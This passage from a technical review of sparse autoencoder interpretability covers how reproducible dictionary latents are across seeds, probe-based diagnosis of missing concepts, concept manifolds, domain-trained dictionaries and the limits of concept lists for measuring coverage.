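The average of 0.80 doesn't contradict the 42%, because 0.80 measures average similarity and 42% is the share of latents above a threshold. An average cosine of 0.80 could mean that 70% of latents count as shared, if 70% of pairs have a cosine of 0.97 and the rest have 0.40, or that all of them do, if every pair has a cosine of 0.80. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries that were half as wide and came from a different place in the model. They searched over training settings and kept the ones with the highest agreement,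 so 0.80 is what careful tuning can reach rather than what to expect from a typical public dictionary.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose that no two different combinations of up to $k$ active latents produce the same activation. Suppose also that the reconstruction is perfect and the data include a suitable set of samples. Then any two such dictionaries must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their latents. The set of samples in the theorem has size

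$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

for a dictionary of width $m$. With 16 latents and $k=3$ that is about 940,000 samples. Song and colleagues trained on only 50,000 samples in that setting and still recovered the planted directions with an MCC of 0.97, so the theorem asks for more than is necessary. But with 16,384 latents and $k=64$ the number is around $10^{363}$, and no real dictionary has perfect reconstruction. The theorem shows that agreement is possible in principle, and how much to expect in practice is a question for experiments.

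Their experiments found a strong relationship with frequency. These are the average cosines between matched latents in the TopK dictionaries:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The rule from Claude 3 Sonnet for the frequency at which a concept has a 50% chance of having a latent came from one dictionary of each size. Half of the concepts at that frequency may get a latent in every run while the other half never do, or each concept may have an even chance in each run. Only retraining can distinguish these possibilities, though the lower agreement between rare latents suggests that chance plays at least some part.

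Coverage can be stable even when agreement between runs is low. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 features. The latents matched the true features with an MCC of 0.95, but different runs matched each other at 0.77. Each dictionary has twice as many latents as there are features, and the spare latents differ between runs. Every run could still have high coverage of a list of the 80 features.

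Song and colleagues found the highest agreement between seeds for TopK and BatchTopK, whereas Paulo and Belrose found more for ReLU. Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries had many latents that rarely fire, which lowered their average agreement. The result seems to depend on tuning and on how the score treats rare latents, so these findings alone are not enough reason to choose either design.

### How often each latent reappears

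Comparing two runs can't show whether a missing latent was unlucky or nearly always goes missing. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k=64$, and used one of them as an anchor. For each latent $i$ in the anchor, they estimated its chance of reappearing as

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7}}{95}$$

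On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. (Another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and width.) More than a third of the latents fell in between, and the overall average implies that these reappeared in around 60% of the other runs on average. If they stand for concepts on a list, a given run would cover each of those concepts with a probability of around 60% on average.

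Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing random sets of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing sets of unstable latents four times as large. Stable latents fire more often, on 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%, but the unstable sets still accounted for about 1.6 times as many firings because they were larger.

Unstable latents also tend to detect rare spelling patterns, such as words that begin with "Tor" or contain "wr", while stable ones more often detect phrases, grammatical roles or broader groups of meanings, such as reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations of unstable latents and 11% of the explanations of stable ones. Using only the explanations, GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy on a test of 100. Coverage of a list of prefixes and word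 fragments would therefore probably vary more between seeds than coverage of a list of grammatical constructions, even if both had the same average.

The share of unstable latents depended on the design, as these results for the same layer and width show:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5% | 62% |
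| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 10% | 52% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 3% | 72% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3% | 62% |

The ReLU dictionary is by far the most reproducible across seeds, but it has the worst reconstruction. Longer training improved reproducibility, but about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Depth and width had less regular effects. In GPT-2, unstable latents fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. Widening the dictionaries to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider dictionaries agree less therefore does not always hold.

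### Different latents, same subspace

When a latent does not reappear, the new dictionary may still capture the same information with other latents. Each run could learn different directions within a region that all the runs share, as with the rotated London and Paris latents in the first section.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries from different seeds on artificial 32-dimensional data containing 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 more that all lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared across seeds almost every time, but the 20 did so only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed far better than chance on the region these features occupy. Twenty directions in a plane are crowded together, so a dictionary can describe activations there in many nearly equivalent ways.

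In GPT-2, the main directions of one run's unstable latents accounted for another run's unstable latents almost as well as for its own. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions also worked about as well on a run from a different seed. So different runs seem to learn different latents in the same region of activation space.

That region is large, however, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for stable latents. The crowded plane may therefore explain only some of the cases. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the artificial model doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

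When a dictionary is retrained from another seed, a concept can lose the single latent that matched it, even if a probe on all the latents detects the concept as well as before. Counting a concept as covered when a small group of latents matches it would make coverage steadier across seeds, but it would also produce more matches by chance.

### Agreement between runs and true recovery

If runs agree because they have all found the model's features, agreement can be used to estimate how well a method recovers those features when nobody can check directly. Choi and colleagues tested this on their artificial data. Agreement across seeds correlated with recovery of the planted features at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. Methods whose latents fired alike across seeds nearly always had latents that fired with the planted features.

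Dictionaries trained from different seeds can sometimes agree with each other without matching the true features. With 3,072 features of moderately uneven frequency, Matching Pursuit dictionaries matched each other with an average cosine of 0.60 but matched the true features at only 0.25, because the runs had converged on many of the same wrong directions. Their activations had a correlation of just 0.12 between runs, so comparing both directions and activations would have exposed the problem.

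Those dictionaries also had about 700 near-duplicate latents, and duplicates can inflate agreement. If two runs each learn the same easy direction five times, that counts as five good matches. In a version of Choi and colleagues' method for the image model CLIP, removing latents with a cosine similarity above 0.6 to one another discarded 41% of the dictionary and lowered agreement from 0.85 to 0.78. The full method, which penalises similar latents that fire together, had almost no duplicates.

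Agreement between seeds could also come from the overall shape of the data rather than from any concept in it. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* controls for this by training dictionaries on random numbers with the same covariance as the real activations and looking for each latent's match in those dictionaries. A latent with an equally good match there provides little evidence of a reproducible concept.

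Matching by direction can also be too strict. Choi and colleagues show a latent in Pythia-160M that fires on sentence-ending punctuation and the token before it. Its matches in two other runs had cosine similarities of 0.65 and 0.79, and both fired in the same kind of context. At a threshold of 0.7, the first match fails even though all three runs cover the concept.

### The same concept list on several seeds

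The direct approach is to score the same list of concepts on each new dictionary. Choi and colleagues did this with the 113 text datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues and with six collections of labelled images, using three seeds per design. On the text datasets, the average AUROC of the best single latent hardly changed between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.01 or less. The designs that were most consistent between runs didn't score clearly higher. At the largest width on Pythia-160M, Choi and colleagues' method scored 0.73 and Matryoshka scored 0.72, even though Matryoshka had the lowest between-run agreement of the seven methods, averaged over four models.

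This is reassuring about the average, but it doesn't show that each run covers the same concepts, because gains on some datasets can cancel losses on others and the results don't include scores for individual datasets. Many of the 113 concepts are also common, so any run is likely to learn them.

Zhang and colleagues looked at individual concepts, but on artificial data. They trained with ten seeds for each setting and found that the seed could substantially change how well a single latent matched a fixed concept. Their main artificial-data results use the best seed, which is reasonable for showing that a good match is possible but would overestimate coverage. If scores are normally distributed across seeds, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

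Neither study shows which natural concepts each retrained dictionary misses, so for now the effect on coverage has to be calculated from assumed probabilities.

Suppose a list has 100 concepts. Half of them get a matching latent with probability 0.9 in each run and the other half with probability 0.3, independently. One run then covers 60 concepts on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. Two runs will usually cover a similar number of concepts, but about 15 of the 60 covered by one run will be missing from the other.

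### Pooling several runs

If a concept counts as covered when at least one of $R$ runs has a latent for it, the expected coverage is

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left[1-(1-p_c)^R\right]$$

where $p_c$ is the chance that a single run covers concept $c$. For the list above, this gives:

| Runs | Concepts with chance 0.9 | Concepts with chance 0.3 | Pooled coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 60% |
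| 2 | 99% | 51% | 75% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% | 83% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 83% | 92% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 99% |

The average coverage of a single run isn't enough to predict the pooled coverage of several. If each of 100 concepts had an independent 0.6 chance of getting a latent in each run, five runs together would cover about 99% of them. If 60 concepts always got a latent and 40 never did, five runs would still cover only 60%. Extra seeds can recover concepts that a run missed by chance, but not concepts that the training text or the recipe rules out every time.

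The reappearance rates of latents give too high an estimate of coverage, because the first run is more likely to have found the easy concepts. In the example, a concept that one run covers has a 75% chance of appearing in the next, while the average chance over the whole list is 60%.

Pooling also adds redundant latents and chance matches. Five dictionaries with 16,384 latents each contain 81,920 in total, and if 52% of each run's latents reappear nearly every time, about 34,000 of the total are redundant copies. In the earlier example with 1,024 latents, the 10% chance of a false match for each concept rises to about 40% for a pool of five. Unless the matching rule is strict, false matches could explain some of the rise from 60% to 92%. Pooling five untrained dictionaries in the same way would show how much, and comparing the pool with a single dictionary five times as wide would show whether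 using different seeds adds coverage beyond what the extra latents add.

To remove the duplicates, Gerasimov and colleagues went through the latents one by one and kept each only if its cosine similarity with every latent already kept was below 0.7. This rule can discard a latent for a separate but related concept, and it keeps the first copy instead of the best one.

They then built a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary and scored 0.673 on single-latent probing, compared with 0.656 for the ordinary one. This gap is too small to mean much, given how noisy Chanin found that test to be. The new dictionary is more reproducible, but choosing the most common latents discards the rarely found ones, and pooling increases coverage by adding those. For covering more of a list,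 it is better to keep them and check each match on new data.

A coverage report should therefore give results for several seeds, with the list, matching rule and training settings held fixed. For the example above, five runs might cover 60 concepts on average, with a range of about 55 to 65. About 30 concepts would have a latent in all five runs, and about 92 in at least one. Reporting the same statistics for untrained dictionaries would show how much of the coverage is due to chance. The number of runs in which each concept had a latent is also useful, though five runs give only a rough estimate. A concept with a 30% chance of having a latent in any one run would be missing from all five about 17% of the time.

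## Finding out why a listed concept seems to be missing

If several retrained dictionaries all lack a latent for a concept, the random seed is less likely to be the cause. The other main possibilities are that the model doesn't represent the concept at that layer, the dictionary failed to capture it, several latents represent it together, or the search missed an existing latent. These need different remedies, and a few linear probes are usually enough to distinguish them.

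### A sequence of probes

All the probes use the same labelled texts, some for training and the rest for testing:

1. **The activations.** Train a probe on $x$. If it fails, try other layers and token positions before blaming the dictionary.
2. **The reconstruction and the error.** Train one new probe on $\hat{x}$ and another on the error $e = x - \hat{x}$. If the dictionary lost the concept, the error probe will succeed and the reconstruction probe will fail.
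3. **All the latents.** Train a probe on $z$, with a penalty on large weights because it has so many of them. It should do about as well as the reconstruction probe or better. If it does much better, the latents respond to the concept but their decoder directions don't carry it into the reconstruction.
4. **Small groups of latents.** Train k-sparse probes with $k$ = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
5. **The original search.** If one latent does well in step 4, find out why the search passed over it.

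Step 2 also has an exact version. The probe from step 1 gives each text a score $w \cdot x$, and this splits into two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e$$

Suppose texts with the concept score 4.0 higher on average than texts without it, and 3.4 of that difference comes from the reconstruction. The dictionary then kept 85% of the signal that this probe uses. A probe newly trained on the reconstruction is a less strict test, because it can amplify a faint trace of the concept. As Deshpande points out, the model's later layers can't adapt in this way because their weights are fixed, so splitting the score difference is a useful second check.

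Ordinary reconstruction error can't replace step 2. Deshpande proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and sparsity while each preserves a different concept better than the other does.

These made-up AUROC values show what the four causes typically look like:

| Activations | Reconstruction | Error | All latents | Best latent | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 | The model doesn't represent the concept linearly here |
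| 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | The dictionary lost it |
| 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.70 | Several latents share it |
| 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.95 | The search missed a latent |

A dictionary can miss a concept because it has no suitable decoder directions or because its encoder doesn't activate the right ones. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) distinguishes these causes by keeping the decoder directions and replacing the encoder with an optimisation that looks for the best sparse code for each activation. If the concept then becomes readable, the encoder was the problem. Choi and colleagues saw both kinds of failure on artificial data.

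*Stop Probing, Start Coding* also reports that a linear probe can work well on the combinations of concepts in its training texts but fail on new ones, so the test texts in step 1 should include new combinations.

### A worked example

Suppose a list of medical concepts includes "records a drug allergy", but a search of the latents' descriptions finds no match. A researcher collects 1,000 clinical notes, 100 of which record a drug allergy. Probes for the concept score 0.97 on the model's activations, 0.95 on the dictionary's reconstruction and 0.65 on the reconstruction error, so the model represents the concept and the dictionary has kept most of it.

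K-sparse probing then turns up three latents that never fire on the same note and have no false alarms:

| Latent | Allergy notes it fires on | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions to antibiotics | 40 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Reactions to painkillers | 30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Reactions to anaesthetics | 15 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Any of the three | 85 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The concept is split among narrower latents. The researcher can count the group as a match or try a dictionary design that splits concepts less. The 15 notes on which none of the latents activate are also worth checking. If they all concern insulin, for example, a latent for insulin may have absorbed the concept on those notes.

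### How a search can miss a latent

A search by direction can fail even when a latent detects the concept perfectly. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK dictionaries can reconstruct a single direction $v$ without error, and that two of these can have decoder directions almost perpendicular to each other's. Their construction uses two latents that lean away from $v$ on opposite sides:

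$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

where $u$ is perpendicular to $v$. When both latents fire equally, the $u$ parts cancel. At $\theta = 80°$, each has a cosine of only 0.17 with $v$, but an activation of 2.88 on both adds up to exactly $v$. Both latents fire whenever the concept is present, so an activation match would find them easily. A causal test on one of them would be misleading, since removing it leaves half of $v$ plus an unwanted component almost three times as long as $v$.

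The choice of labelled texts can also lead a search to the wrong latent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for latents that detect whether a question is answerable. On texts like those used for the search, the best latents had an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for linear probes. Adding more latents improved accuracy on those texts but not on other kinds of text. The dictionary for one layer did have good latents for several of the other datasets, but the search on the first dataset had not picked them.

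Some concepts apply to a stretch of text longer than one token. In 2026, Anthropic researchers writing on Transformer Circuits Thread compared ordinary dictionaries with ones trained on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn. In one example, the ordinary dictionary's strongest latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent of the dictionary trained on averages was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

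### Concepts that follow a curve

A concept can also be hard to find because the model doesn't store it as a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts whose values lie along a curve or surface, which they call a manifold. In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, the days of the week form a circle and years form a helix. Moving an activation gradually along such a curve, from the average for one day to the average for the next, changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the curves affect the model's behaviour.

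Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways for a dictionary to represent a curve:

- **Capture:** the same small group of latents fires everywhere on the curve, and their decoder directions span the space that contains it. A circle lies in a plane, so two directions can span its space.
- **Shattering:** different latents fire on different stretches of the curve, with almost no overlap.
- **Dilution:** many latents fire on overlapping stretches, and no small group can reconstruct the whole curve.

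Good reconstruction of a curve provably implies capture if $k$ decoder directions span the curve's $k$-dimensional space and the cosine between any two directions in the dictionary is below $1/(2k-1)$, which is 1/3 for a circle. The proof also assumes an ideal encoder. A wide dictionary with near-duplicate latents would violate the cosine condition, so the theorem gives little reason to expect capture in practice.

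On artificial data with 48 known manifolds, four of them present in each sample, TopK dictionaries came closest to capture when about four latents were active. With many more active latents, they showed dilution. Bhalla and colleagues then trained five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B and reconstructed each curve from a growing number of latents. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies, which puts these dictionaries in the dilution regime.

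The effect on coverage depends on the wording of the listed concept. Many latents were selective for a particular day, so "Wednesday" may have a good match even if "day of the week" has none. For years, most dictionaries had latents that fire on years with a particular last digit, and others that carry information about the decade. Suppose a test covers each year from 1900 to 1999 equally often, and the dictionary has one latent for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s. Each has an F1 of 0.18 for "1987". Combining them with OR lowers the F1 to 0.10, while AND gives a perfect match.

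Curves also complicate step 1 of the diagnosis. If the days of the week lie evenly around a circle, a linear probe can separate Wednesday from the rest, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday together, because no straight line divides those three from the other four. A probe with a hidden layer could separate them. A linear probe could also be trained to predict the day's position on the circle, given by $\cos(2\pi t/7)$ and $\sin(2\pi t/7)$ for day $t$.

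To find the latents that share a curve, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which ones fire together. They set $s_i$ to 1 if latent $i$ fires and −1 if it doesn't, and fitted the model

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between latents $i$ and $j$. Latents that capture a curve together have positive links, and latents that shatter it have negative ones, since each fires where the other doesn't. On colours, days and temperatures, these links separated the groups clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent fires when another does, but cosine similarity between decoder directions did not. The comparison used only three latents per concept, which Bhalla and colleagues had chosen with labels, and they describe such grouping as a workaround.

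### Can common curves use up the latents?

A curve could also cause an unrelated concept to go missing. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a way of dividing $N$ latents among features. If feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and has $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

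When every feature is a single direction, each needs only one latent, and a dictionary with $N$ latents reaches its lowest loss by covering the $N$ most common features. This fits the frequency rule found in Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature shaped like a circle can use many more latents. Michaud and colleagues trained small ReLU dictionaries on points around a circle, and the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of latents divided the circle into shorter and shorter arcs.

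They then simulated a dictionary in which the most common feature is a manifold whose loss falls slowly, as $n^{-\beta}$, and every other feature is a single direction with frequency proportional to $i^{-1.5}$. When $\beta$ was small, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all went to the manifold.

A rough calculation shows why. Each latent goes wherever it reduces the loss most. The $n$th latent on the manifold reduces the loss by about $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$, and a latent for a new feature $i$ reduces it by $i^{-1.5}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the 97-millionth latent on the manifold reduces the loss by about $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$, nearly as much as the latent for the 3-millionth feature, which reduces it by about $1.9 \times 10^{-10}$. In such a case, widening the dictionary would be an inefficient way to recover a rare concept.

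Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way. When the points in their toy data also varied in distance from the centre, the dictionaries stopped dividing up the manifold, and extra latents soon brought no benefit. If real manifolds have this shape, they may not cause the problem. Bhalla and colleagues found that latents do divide up curves in a real model, but they did not show that rarer concepts lose their latents as a result.

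### Detecting harmful requests

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran most of these diagnostic steps on the concept of harmful intent in a user's prompt. They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and trained on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text meant to get around the model's refusals).

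A second test set of 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and used new jailbreaks. It also included harmful-looking prompts with a harmless purpose, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. Smith and colleagues expected probes trained on latents to do well on this set, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training prompts.

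Instead, a linear probe on the activations generalized better than probes on the latents. Its AUROC was 1.0 on prompts like the training ones and above 0.999 on the new ones. Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit even the training prompts. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training prompts and were nearly perfect on similar ones, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar advantage for ordinary probes in parallel work.

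Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the reconstructions. The table shows how much lower these scored than probes on the original activations:

| Dictionary | Training prompts | Similar prompts | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction seems to have lost nothing important on prompts similar to the training texts. On new kinds of prompt, the loss is about 27 times as large for the original dictionary and 16 times as large for the fine-tuned one. A diagnosis based only on texts like the training ones would have missed this problem.

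The probes therefore rule out the first cause, that the model lacks the concept. The dictionary lost some of the relevant information, and what it kept was spread over several latents. Smith and colleagues suggest four reasons for the poor results and suspect a mixture of them:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no small group of latents for it.
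- It may be a simple combination, but the dictionary may have learned the parts badly.
- Some of the directions it needs may be missing from the dictionary.
- The dictionary may represent accidental patterns as well as it represents the real signal, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the signal.

The loss in the reconstructions is direct evidence that directions are missing. The first reason is harder to test, and it is the most serious for SAEs because better training wouldn't fix it. The comparison is slightly unfair to the latents because Smith and colleagues had used them to clean the data. One latent that separated the classes well responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Removing such clues probably helped the linear probe too.

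Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

### Training on the missing subject

Gemma Scope's dictionaries were not trained on the chat model's replies, which might be why they lacked latents for harmful intent. Fine-tuning them on chats closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training from scratch on chats did about as well, and adding the probe's prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference. Missing training data therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not all.

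An earlier post, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, describes a similar case in the chat model Qwen1.5 0.5B. A dictionary trained on web text could not reconstruct the model's "refusal direction" from a few interpretable latents. A dictionary trained on chats did this better and had better latents for steering the model towards refusal.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. On medical text, these dictionaries explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries. The medical dictionaries had latents for infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste, whereas the examples from Gemma Scope were mostly general, such as latents for "often" and "get". But O'Neill and colleagues didn't report searching Gemma Scope for a mononucleosis latent, so the examples don't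 show that it lacked one.

Their analysis of the reconstruction error is more informative. They fitted a linear map to predict the error $e$ from the activation $x$, reasoning that predictable error points to linear features missing from the dictionary. The error was less predictable for the medical dictionaries than for Gemma Scope, so the medical dictionaries were apparently missing fewer of these features.

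Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, kept the general dictionary unchanged and trained a second one, with 1,024 latents, to reconstruct its errors on a chosen subject. This fits cases where the diagnosis finds the concept in the error. They compared it with fine-tuning the whole dictionary on the same subject. The table gives the variance explained for the model Qwen-2.5-7B:

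| Subject | General dictionary | With added latents | Fully fine-tuned | Fully fine-tuned, on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.837 | 0.448 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.829 | 0.517 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.850 | 0.515 |

The general dictionary explained 0.719 of the variance on general text. Full fine-tuning gave the best results on each subject but sharply lowered this figure. Adding latents changed it by less than 1% and activated about five more latents per token on the subject's own text. When trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, however, the added latents could lower the variance explained on general text by up to 31%.

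Koriagin and colleagues compared five of the new chemistry latents with the latents in the general dictionary whose decoder directions were closest. The closest matches for a latent about hydrogen chemistry concerned personal relationships, uses of compounds and synthetic processes. The closest matches for a latent about oxygen in chemical contexts concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and risk. The new latents therefore don't seem to be copies of existing ones, but comparing directions can miss an existing match, and five examples are very few.

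Training and test texts can differ in length as well as subject. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that Anders and Bloom found that dictionaries trained on texts of a certain length generalised poorly to longer ones. It is worth checking whether the dictionary captures the concept in shorter texts before training a new one.

Scoring the same concept list before and after adding latents trained on a subject's text would better test whether that text recovers missing concepts. For the drug-allergy example, a researcher could compare the general dictionary with two extended versions, one adding 1,024 latents trained on the dictionary's errors on medical text and the other adding 1,024 trained on its errors on ordinary text. If both versions cover more medical concepts than the general dictionary, and by the same amount, the gain comes from having more latents. If only the medical version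 improves, the gain comes from the text used for training.

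## What a list cannot show about concepts nobody wrote down

Rescoring a medical list shows whether new latents match more of its concepts, but does not measure coverage of medical concepts missing from the list. A coverage score depends on the dictionary, the matching rule and the list, and changing the list can change the score as much as changing the dictionary.

### One dictionary, two scores

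In the search on Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept's chance of having a latent rose in an S-shape with the logarithm of its frequency. For the largest dictionary, it reached 50% at roughly 80 mentions per billion tokens. A simple curve with that shape and midpoint is

$$p(f) = \frac{f}{f + 80}$$

where $f$ is the number of mentions per billion tokens. (The steepness is made up.)

| Mentions per billion tokens | Chance of a latent |
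|---|---|
| 8,000 | 99% |
| 800 | 91% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 8 | 9% |

With the same dictionary and matching rule, expected coverage is 95% for a list where half the concepts have 8,000 mentions and half have 800, but 30% for a list where half have 80 and half have 8. Both scores are correct, but people who write lists from memory probably think of familiar things first, so their lists will tend to give high scores.

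### When a list can stand for a wider population

A list can support a claim about concepts that aren't on it if someone draws the list at random from a defined population. Suppose a researcher picks 200 towns at random from a gazetteer of 40,000 and finds latents for 120. Coverage of the whole gazetteer is then about 60%, give or take 7 percentage points. This estimate doesn't extend to concepts outside the gazetteer, such as chemicals or emotions.

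Even with a defined population, the researcher has to decide whether to count every concept equally or weight each one by how often it occurs. In a population of 100 concepts with 8,000 mentions each and 10,000 with 8 each, the dictionary on the curve above covers about 10% of the concepts, but those concepts account for 91% of the mentions. The first figure is more relevant to building an inventory, and the second to explaining typical text.

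No one has defined such a population for everything a language model represents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, say it would require a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They illustrate the difficulty with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because each input then activates only one latent instead of two.

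Which of these dictionaries looks complete depends on the list. If all nine combinations are equally common, the "blue" latent has an F1 of 0.5 for "blue square", and the "blue square" latent has an F1 of 0.5 for "blue". At a threshold of 0.8, the small dictionary therefore covers every item on a list of the six colours and shapes but none on a list of the nine combinations, while the larger dictionary does the reverse.

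Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations in GPT-2. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of an ordinary dictionary. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction. The dictionary's latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so they did not fully account for the latents.

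Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. Until someone finds them, a claim such as "this dictionary covers 60% of the model's concepts" has no agreed denominator.

### Lists taken from the dictionary itself

A coverage test is circular if it takes its concepts from the dictionary's own latents, which are convenient because there are many of them and they often come with descriptions. AxBench has this limitation when used as a coverage test, but its purpose is to compare methods of detection and steering.

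The same limit applies when researchers use a dictionary to look for gaps elsewhere. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues ran ten benchmarks through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded which latents of a public dictionary the benchmarks activated. They identified 314 latents, about 1% of the total, as missing from the whole suite, including one about regulatory classification and compliance. Here the dictionary is the list, and the benchmarks are tested for coverage. As Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge, the method can only detect gaps for concepts that the dictionary represents. If the dictionary has no latent for drug allergies, the method cannot detect that a set of medical benchmarks never mentions them.

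Taking the list from a second dictionary makes the test less circular, because the first dictionary can fail it. However, if both dictionaries learned from the same web text, they may lack the same rare concepts.

### What the reconstruction error contains

The reconstruction error includes everything the dictionary failed to rebuild, whether or not anyone has named it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split it into two parts. They fitted a linear map $B$ that predicts the error from the activation, which gives

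$$x = \hat{x} + Bx + r$$

Here $Bx$ is the linear error and $r$, the part the map can't predict, is the nonlinear error. A feature the dictionary missed should show up mainly in $Bx$, because the feature is a direction in the activation, which a linear map can read. O'Neill and colleagues relied on similar reasoning for their medical dictionaries.

Across public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. In the middle layers, widening a dictionary at a fixed L0 reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. Engels and colleagues infer that the features a wider dictionary goes on to learn must come from the linear part. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the total unexplained variance as

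$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

for a dictionary of width $W$, and put the nonlinear part at 0.122. This gives:

| Width | Features not yet learned | Other linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 31.1% |
| 1,048,576 | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 18.6% |

If the trend continues, more than half of the error at a width of a million would remain no matter how wide the dictionary became. The last row is an extrapolation far beyond any dictionary Engels and colleagues tested.

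They also checked whether the nonlinear error contains missed features. A dictionary trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. The nonlinear error therefore probably contains fewer missed features, but the differences are too modest to show that it contains none. Leaving it out also harms the model's predictions, since adding it back to the reconstruction improved them roughly in proportion to the error's size.

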